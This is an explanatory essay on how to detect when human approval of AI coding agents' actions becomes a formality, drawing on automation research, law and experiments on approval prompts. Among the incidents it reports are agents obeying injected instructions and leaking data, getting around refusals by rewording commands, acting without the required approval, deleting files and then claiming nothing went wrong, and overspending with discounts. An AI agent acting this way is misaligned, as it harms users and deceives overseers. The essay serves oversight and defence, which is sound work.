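# When human approval of AI agent actions becomes a formality, and how to detect it

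## What human approval of an agent's actions is, and when it is nominal

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on its own towards a goal that a person has set. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan over long sequences of steps, use external tools and work with limited or intermittent human oversight. For instance, a coding agent told to repair a failing test reads files, edits them, runs commands and installs software until the test passes. Many such agents have an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person, called the reviewer, to approve an action before taking it.

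An approval step is meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect. It works only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. A fast stream of requests, a prompt with too little information or a long run of harmless cases can erase that difference. The records will look the same either way, since they show the request, the reviewer's name, the time and the approval.

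### How an approval step works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called the harness, which carries out the commands that the model writes. The harness checks each command against a set of rules. It runs some commands immediately, such as those that read a file, blocks others, and sends the rest to the reviewer. A typical approval prompt shows the command, perhaps with the model's one-line description of its purpose, and lets the reviewer answer yes, no, or yes to this and all similar commands.

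When the reviewer approves a command, the harness runs it with whatever access the reviewer has given the agent and returns the result to the model, and the agent continues. An engineer can usually undo an edit to a file, but may not be able to undo the deletion of a database or the posting of a password on a public site. If the reviewer approves all similar commands, later ones run without a person reviewing them first.

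If the reviewer refuses, the command does not run, and the model receives the refusal, along with any reason the reviewer typed. The refusal blocks only that action, so the agent may then stop, ask for instructions or try another way to reach the same goal.

A request is harmful if the people responsible for the system would refuse it once they fully understood what it would do. The reviewer does not have to know whether the cause is a mistake by the model, an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page the agent read, or an aim that conflicts with what the user wanted.

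Some harm comes from the combined effect of many actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A reviewer who saw each discount separately might have approved them all, with good reason in most cases. Approving actions one at a time is a poor way to prevent this kind of failure, however careful the reviewer.

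In an illustrative example, one engineer answers approval requests from six coding agents. The tempo, the number of requests the agents send per hour, is 120, which is one every 30 seconds or 960 in an eight-hour day. The base rate of harm, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 1%, so the engineer sees an average of 9.6 harmful requests a day among about 950 harmless ones. A real team would rarely know its base rate, which might well be lower.

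### Approval on the scale of automation

Engineers studied this arrangement long before language models existed. They called it supervisory control, a term that goes back to the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) defines it as a process in which a human operator interacts with a computer from time to time, receiving feedback from it and giving commands to whatever it controls. The operator plans the task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors for errors, intervenes when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learns from the result. An engineer who works with coding agents does all of this. Approval prompts are part of monitoring and intervening, but the machine determines when they occur.

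The usual scale for dividing work between person and machine has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The right-hand column, added here, shows where common ways of overseeing an agent fall on that scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Oversight of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | |
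| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Agent gives advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval before action |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | Limited time to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Monitoring with a stop button |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Logs that someone may consult |
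| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

Level 5 is also called management by consent, and level 6 is called management by exception. The stop button's placement is approximate because the scale has no level for it, and pressing the button affects only actions the agent has not yet taken.

Levels 5 to 7 differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. At level 5 the agent waits, at level 6 it acts when the time runs out, and at level 7 it has already acted. If a reviewer approves everything at level 5, the same actions go through as at level 7, only after a short delay. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reaches the same conclusion about software that recommends decisions. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process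 is in effect automated.

Experiments with drone operators show that a button press can reveal little about the operator's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues review two studies by Ruff and co-workers. In the earlier one, people supervised one, two or four drones, and management by consent gave them a better grasp of the situation and better results than either manual control or management by exception. In the later one, management by consent and management by exception performed equally well. Operators under management by exception did not let the time limit run out. They saw what the computer was about to do and did it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these operators either weighed the computer's recommendations poorly or did not trust them, but the operators' actions alone could not show which.

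Mitchell and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with four drones per operator. Management by exception scored best on several performance measures, but it also led to more cases of drones mistakenly destroying friendly targets. Average performance can improve while rare disasters become more common, and the purpose of an approval step is to prevent those disasters.

However, a single number per system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In this fuller sense, the level of automation is how much of each of the four stages the machine does.

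Each of the six coding agents decides which files to read, works out what is wrong and chooses a remedy without asking. It needs approval only for the last stage, the action itself. The engineer may hold a level-5 veto over that action while the first three stages run at level 7 or higher. The approval request is the product of those earlier stages, so if the agent overlooked a file showing that a database is in live use, the request to delete the database will not include that fact. EDPS makes the same point about decision-support software, noting that what reaches the person often reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions that the system has already made.

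### One test for a nominal approval

A human's approval of an agent's action is substantive if the reviewer would have refused had the request been harmful, in which case approval lowers the chance of harm. It is nominal if the reviewer would have approved regardless. Reviewers grant nominal approval about as readily to harmful requests as to harmless ones, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

Approval records don't easily show whether a reviewer would have stopped a harmful action. Suppose an engineer approves a harmless change to a configuration file. The approval is correct whether the engineer read every line or pressed the key while looking at another window. The difference would appear only if the change were harmful. Whether approval is nominal therefore depends on how the reviewer decides across many requests, both harmless and harmful, and can't be judged from a single approval.

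Counting refusals doesn't help much either. Suppose one engineer refuses one request in 20, more or less at random, because a few refusals look conscientious. That makes 48 refusals in a day of 960 requests, and about nine of the 9.6 harmful requests still go through. A more discerning colleague refuses 80% of harmful requests (the catch rate) and 2% of harmless ones (the false refusal rate). The colleague refuses only about 27 requests that day but lets through fewer than two harmful ones. Judged only by the number of refusals, the first engineer looks stricter. For the same reason, Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts does not by itself show that those users are careless.

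Most approval falls between these extremes, and even one person's approvals vary in quality over a day. An engineer may carefully check any command that deletes data but approve software package installations without checking them, although an attacker could exploit those more easily. Approval is then substantive for deletions and nominal for packages, so a single judgment of the whole approval step would hide the difference.

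Approval can also be substantive without being useful. A reviewer who refuses nearly every harmful request and half of the harmless ones passes the test, but the agents would get little done and the team would soon switch the prompts off. The EDPS definition of effective oversight is stricter and requires a tangible positive effect on outcomes, including quality and fairness as well as the prevention of harm. For an approval step, the narrower question of whether harmful requests are refused more often than harmless ones comes first, because the other benefits depend on it.

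### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

The test shows whether approval is nominal, but not why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues give the most useful account of the reasons in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

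Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button or a process that ignores the person's input by default. With coding agents, a pseudo-option might be a prompt that appears after the command has run, or a refusal that the agent gets around by rewriting the command in a form the rules allow. In an example from the EDPS, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

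Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. An engineer can refuse a command to copy customer records to an unknown address without understanding the rest of the agent's plan. But someone who sees only a script's name has little information to judge it by, however diligent they are.

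The third condition, self-control, is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or tedium can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it. They class such oversight as ineffective, and the fault lies in the job. Reviewing 950 harmless requests a day from six busy coding agents can be just as monotonous. Time pressure affects other conditions. A few seconds per decision may be too short to find out what a request involves, and in extreme cases too short to press the button.

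Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Malice can prevent this, but role conflict is probably a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring system but also invite only the best candidates. The engineer has a similar conflict, having to refuse dangerous commands while wanting to finish the work on time. A duty to give reasons can make matters worse, because if reviewers must write a report for every refusal but not for an approval, some will approve actions they would otherwise have stopped. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds ideas from research on work design. It acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to keep out people with conflicting interests, and suggests that making the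 work more motivating could make fitting intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what a person needs to be morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an engineer who had no means of seeing what a command would do is not responsible for the damage, even if the log records the engineer's approval. They note that their account is moral, not legal, and a court or an employer may see it otherwise. Still, it undercuts the common defence that nominal approval at least settles who answers for a mistake.

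The four conditions are weak as a standard of judgment because they don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient" or which intentions are "fitting". Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. As a result, nearly any organisation can claim to satisfy the conditions. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies whose analysis of 41 policy documents they discuss, wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that no one relies on people to oversee a system until they have been shown to be able to. That seems right for approval steps. The conditions are useful for finding out why a reviewer misses harmful requests, but establishing whether the reviewer misses them requires measurement.

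### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers first encountered nominal approval in decisions about people, such as loans, benefits and dismissals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee approve every automated decision as a matter of routine. But under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a machine's output with no actual influence on the result. For the review to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. As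 evidence, a company would need to produce the reviewer's mandate, the material the reviewer saw and, ideally, cases in which the reviewer departed from the machine's proposal.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that employees in a risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and regarded their part as little more than symbolic. The ruling matters for anyone who keeps approval records, because Uber could say that people had been involved but lost without proof of what they knew and did in each case.

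The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the distinction into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The evidence would be an account of what the human and the system each contributed to the decision. It would be hard to show that a reviewer who saw only a risk score was meaningfully involved.

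Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues, working from the text shortly before its final adoption, match these abilities to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. This gap matters for agents because an attacker's hidden instructions arrive with the input. Evidence of compliance with Article 14 would include interface designs,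 instructions, training records and working controls, as well as some demonstration that the oversight achieves its aim.

That obligation does not yet apply because the EU postponed it with an amending law in 2026. The Council of the EU gave the law its final approval on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. Article 14 will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as education and the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

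The engineer with six coding agents would usually fall outside all of these rules. A command to delete a directory is not a decision about a person, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents qualify as AI systems under the AI Act without necessarily being high-risk. They add that the Act's oversight provisions suit agents badly because agents are supposed to work largely without people. The legal tests are still a fair guide to what an outsider would want to see after an accident. But none of them sets a minimum catch rate, so a company could produce a mandate, a training certificate and a working stop button for a reviewer who approves everything. The GDPR guidelines come closest to excluding that case because they require the reviewer to have actual influence on the result.

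## Checking whether the prompt contains what the decision needs

The easiest check on an approval step requires only copies of its prompts. It tests whether a careful expert with unlimited time could tell a harmful request from a harmless one using only what the prompt shows. If not, approval is a formality, and giving the reviewer more time, training or motivation will not change that.

If a harmful request and a harmless one produce the same prompt, a reviewer who sees only the prompt can't tell them apart. Whether the reviewer approves both, refuses both or chooses at random, over many such requests the catch rate will equal the false refusal rate (a sensitivity, or d′, of zero). Being stricter raises both rates equally.

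Reviewers can look beyond the prompt, for example by opening the script that a command will run or scrolling back through the agent's session. But if an approval step depends on these checks, it needs separate evidence that reviewers do them. The engineer with six agents has only 30 seconds per request in which to do them.

### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval prompt that fails this check. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The user has given the agent permission to send files, the auditor is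 an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

In the same job without the attacker, the agent adds up the invoices, writes the totals to report.csv and asks to send the file to the auditor. The prompt is identical, so the reviewer can't tell the two requests apart without two facts it leaves out, the user's restriction to totals and the source of the file's contents.

Hossain and colleagues call the invoice case a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the proposed action and its details. The two need different remedies, because displaying the recipient's address prominently would expose the prohibited transfer but would not help a reviewer recognise the invoice violation. The invoice case is easier to deal with than the vending machine's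 discounts, where the loss built up over many sales, because a reviewer who knew enough to refuse could prevent the harm with a single refusal.

Reviewers' usual habits would not help in the invoice case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 31.8% said they check the named file, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. About two thirds were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task. These habits are sensible, but the file name in this case is ordinary, and the user did ask the agent to send the auditor a report.

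### Four prompts compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much difference the missing facts make. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. After two practice rounds, each volunteer answered six harmful and six harmless requests, making 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some had 12 steps.

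The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the pending action. For the invoices, it quoted the user's restriction at the top and placed the file's history beside the proposed transfer. It also included a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger did not label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

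Each row of the table covers 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

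From the first prompt to the last, the catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, while the false refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Reviewers with more information became somewhat stricter, but mainly they became better at telling which requests to refuse. The work also became more demanding, with scores on a standard workload questionnaire of 27.3 for the conventional prompt, 44.3 for the log and 43.0 for the ledger.

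Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Approvals of harmful requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. They were a further 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which rearranges the same facts, but this second drop is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, scenarios and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The ledger may therefore have had no effect on harmful approvals, or even slightly increased them. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

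Approval was not entirely a formality even with the conventional prompt, since reviewers refused 45.0% of harmful requests and only 8.3% of harmless ones. But it may have been much closer to a formality for cumulative violations. Among the harmful requests shown with the log or the ledger, 40 of every 120 were local violations and 80 were cumulative. If the conventional prompt had the same mix and its reviewers caught every local violation, they refused only 14 of the 80 cumulative ones, or 17.5%. The true split is unknown because Hossain and colleagues give results by type only for the log and the ledger.

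Reviewers also approved some violations when the facts were on screen. Those using the ledger approved 22 of the 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 for those using the log. When a violation depended on a chain of links across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. These subgroups are small and overlap, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses a long chain too much.

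Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than most reviewers would see at work, and the volunteers may differ from professional reviewers. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how a real team would perform. The comparison between prompts is more useful, but it could also change when harmful requests are rare.

### When the reviewer can see everything the agent did

One remedy for missing facts is to show the agent's whole record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well that works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web for a person and displays its plan, each of its actions and screenshots.

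In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

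The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could happen with an approval prompt that shows a plan or a stated purpose, because a step in a sensible plan can still be executed badly.

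For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface, linked it to the underlying record and compared it with the ordinary display. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

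With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants also judged finished answers rather than pending actions, and they could use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have evened out their accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a prompt by how quickly reviewers work with it or how sure they feel.

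One possible reason for the misplaced confidence is that the summary relied on the agent's own report. The new interface displayed a green tick beside each requirement the agent said it had met, even if the agent was wrong. Hossain and colleagues' ledger took its facts only from a separate recorder of the agent's actions. Reviewers using the ledger had confidence that matched their accuracy slightly better than reviewers using the log did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the source of the facts explains the results, but it is safer to take the facts in a prompt from something other than the agent under review.

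An independent recorder can also miss violations. The statements in the ledger experiment were correct by design, but Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to produce them. Of 120 violations, it detected 107, flagged six as lacking the evidence to judge, and missed seven. A reviewer who relied on the summary would get no warning of those seven.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and here too they felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that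 making an agent's actions visible does not ensure effective oversight, and recommends grouping the actions by goal instead of listing them in time order.

### Commands that do not reveal their effects

The system already had the facts missing from the invoice prompt. But for many commands, the missing fact is in code that the command will run, and the session's log may not contain it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO" is slang for letting an agent run without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, cover 13 products and come mostly from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Agents erased entire drives, overwrote source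 code and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether users had recovered from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues identify user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not the command's effect on files. Some reports fall into both groups.

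One example comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt displayed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, but it didn't show the changed text itself. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. The prompt passes the basic check because an expert with enough time could have worked out what the script would do, though a hurried reviewer might well fail to understand it.

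The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the approval prompt does not show that code. Similarly, `cargo build` is an ordinary command for compiling a Rust program, but if an attacker has tampered with a package the program uses, it can read the user's login keys and change their command-line settings. Even an expert cannot tell from either prompt whether the command is harmful.

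When the prompt doesn't show an action's effect, the agent's own description is a poor substitute. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. Of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% describe an agent that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These reports cannot show how often approval prompts fail, because people post about lost files far more readily than about files saved by a refusal, and nobody counted the prompts that users answered correctly. The labels also come partly from an AI agent, which applied the researchers' categories to all 290 reports before the researchers reviewed its output. The reports do show that uninformative prompts have contributed to real damage.

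Many approval prompts give the user little information on which to base a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Some prompts ask little more than whether to allow the action, while others explain the risk, show a before-and-after comparison of a file or let the user expand the details. Most show the raw command on a single line. The before-and-after comparisons usually accompany file edits, where the change is already part of the request. Shell commands can hide far more, but they usually get only the single line.

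*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the unlimited-time check, with AI models as the approvers. It illustrates the problem with `make clean && make`, a command meant to remove the leftovers of an earlier build and compile the program again. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what the command deletes, which might be only the leftovers in one project but the source code and its entire history in another.

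The experiment used 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. One approver read the whole conversation and the command. It blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not tell which ones were safe. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the same approver a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted network connections. With this report, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe twins.

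Giving the approver a model's prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files it referred to, worked less well than showing the observed effects. Fewer tasks ended in harm, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. People might do better or worse than these models, which do not get tired but can misread evidence. A trial run shows only what the code did that time, and an attacker could write code that causes harm only after the trial.

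### How to audit a prompt

The following procedure takes one kind of action at a time and should run in a test environment where nothing takes effect.

1. Trigger each kind of action that should require approval, and save an image of exactly what the reviewer sees. Do not assume that a prompt will appear. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that permission to "Needs approval".

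2. Note whether the prompt shows the exact action and its target, the user's original restrictions, the source of any data involved, the expected effect and whether someone could undo it. For commands, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests also asking whether the target depends on a broad wildcard, a pattern that may match many files, and whether the output could contain a password or key. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) counts the display of resources and consequences as evidence for the effectiveness of human approval.

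3. Take a harmless request and change something that makes it harmful, such as the code inside a script, the source of an attachment or the user's instructions. Generate the prompt again. If the two prompts are identical, approval based on the prompt is nominal for that kind of harm, and there is no need to test anyone.

4. If the prompts differ, mix up several such pairs and show them to at least three people who know the work well. Give them no time limit and no other information, and let them answer "harmful", "harmless" or "cannot tell". If they often cannot tell, or call the harmless versions harmful about as often as the harmful ones, the prompt fails.

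5. Check the answer key as well as the prompt. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had authority to make 106 proposed changes, without seeing the researchers' labels. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the majority accepted six of the 58 changes that the researchers' rules prohibited. Disagreement of this kind may mean that the user's instructions were ambiguous, which a better prompt cannot fix.

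6. Remove everything that the agent wrote about its own purpose or results, and repeat the test with fresh pairs. If the experts now fail, the approval step depends on the agent describing itself accurately.

7. Record the result for each kind of action, along with the missing fact, and repeat the audit whenever the prompt or the harness changes. For the invoice example, the entry would be that sending files fails because the prompt omits the user's restriction and the source of the attachment.

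## Calculating how much information an approval carries

A prompt that passes the audit gives a reviewer the means to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out how well reviewers use those means, a team has to count their decisions on requests whose true nature someone has established independently. Each request falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was harmful and whether the reviewer approved it. These are the counts for the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were harmful:

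| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 66 | 54 | 120 |
| Harmless | 110 | 10 | 120 |

The catch rate is 54/120, or 45.0%, and the false refusal rate is 10/120, or 8.3%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the mix of requests, as long as the reviewers keep judging the same way.

Medicine uses the same table to judge diagnostic tests, but under different names. In *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022) call the equivalents of the catch rate and the false refusal rate "sensitivity" and the "false positive rate". Here, as in signal detection theory, sensitivity means d′, which combines the two rates.

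### Why accuracy and the approval rate mislead

Accuracy is the share of decisions that were correct. In the experiment, it was 68.3% with the conventional prompt and 80.8% with the ledger prompt, which arranged the agent's history around the pending action. A person who approved everything would have scored 50%.

Suppose the reviewers kept the same two rates but only 1% of requests were harmful. Of 10,000 requests, 100 would be harmful and 9,900 harmless. With the conventional prompt, they would refuse 45 of the harmful requests and approve 9,075 of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 91.2%. With the ledger, they would refuse about 76 and approve about 8,498, for an accuracy of 85.7%. The person who approves everything would now be right 99% of the time.

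The ranking has reversed, although nobody's judgment has changed. At a 1% base rate, nearly every request is harmless, and accuracy gives a needless refusal the same weight as a missed disaster.

The approval rate is no better because, like a count of refusals, it takes no account of which requests the reviewer refused.

The catch rate is also not enough on its own, since a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) warns that a test of how well people check an AI assistant's work rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they catch. Its test design places true but surprising statements beside the errors so that needless corrections are counted too.

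### Sensitivity and the criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

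Applied to approvals, the theory represents the reviewer's impression of how dangerous each request is as a number. Harmful requests usually produce higher numbers than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the numbers in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The reviewer refuses any request whose number is above a cutoff.

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence to refuse, and so leans towards approval.

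Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to work out both quantities:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, and any spreadsheet will calculate it. For the conventional prompt, z(45.0%) is −0.126 and z(8.3%) is −1.383. Therefore d′ = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.26, and c = ½ × 1.509 = 0.75. The same steps give the values for the other three prompts:

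| Prompt | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with fuller prompts could tell the requests apart better, and they also refused on weaker evidence. If reviewers with the conventional prompt had only become stricter, refusing 14.2% of harmless requests as the ledger group did, their catch rate would have risen from 45.0% to 57.3%, according to the formulas. The ledger group caught 75.8%. By this estimate, greater strictness accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point improvement, and better discernment accounts for the rest.

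The two faults have different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, helps to explain a low d′. Under this framework, reviewers can monitor successfully only if they can notice relevant cues and tell them apart, and a poorly designed interface, too little time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training can impair this ability. Telling reviewers to be stricter fixes none of these problems and instead moves the cutoff, so they refuse more requests of both kinds.

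The criterion can also change while sensitivity stays about the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured this in AI agents that had to decide whether to carry out a task or hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, meaning the newer model was readier to act. These values imply that it held back on about 46% of the tasks where it should have, down from 56%, and on about 8% of the tasks where it should have acted, down from 13%. The first drop alone would make the newer model look worse at recognising when to hold back.

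When a reviewer refuses all the harmful requests in a test, or none of the harmless ones, z becomes infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of refusals and one to the number of requests. A reviewer who refuses all ten harmful requests then has a catch rate of 10.5/11, or 95.5%. With this correction, a reviewer who approves everything gets a d′ of exactly zero if the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

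Pooling several reviewers in one table usually makes them look less discerning than they are. Suppose one reviewer refuses 90% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, while another refuses 50% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 1.28, but their pooled rates of 70% and 30% give a d′ of 1.05, because pooling makes their difference in strictness look like difficulty telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures for the four prompts each pool 20 people, so they may be somewhat low.

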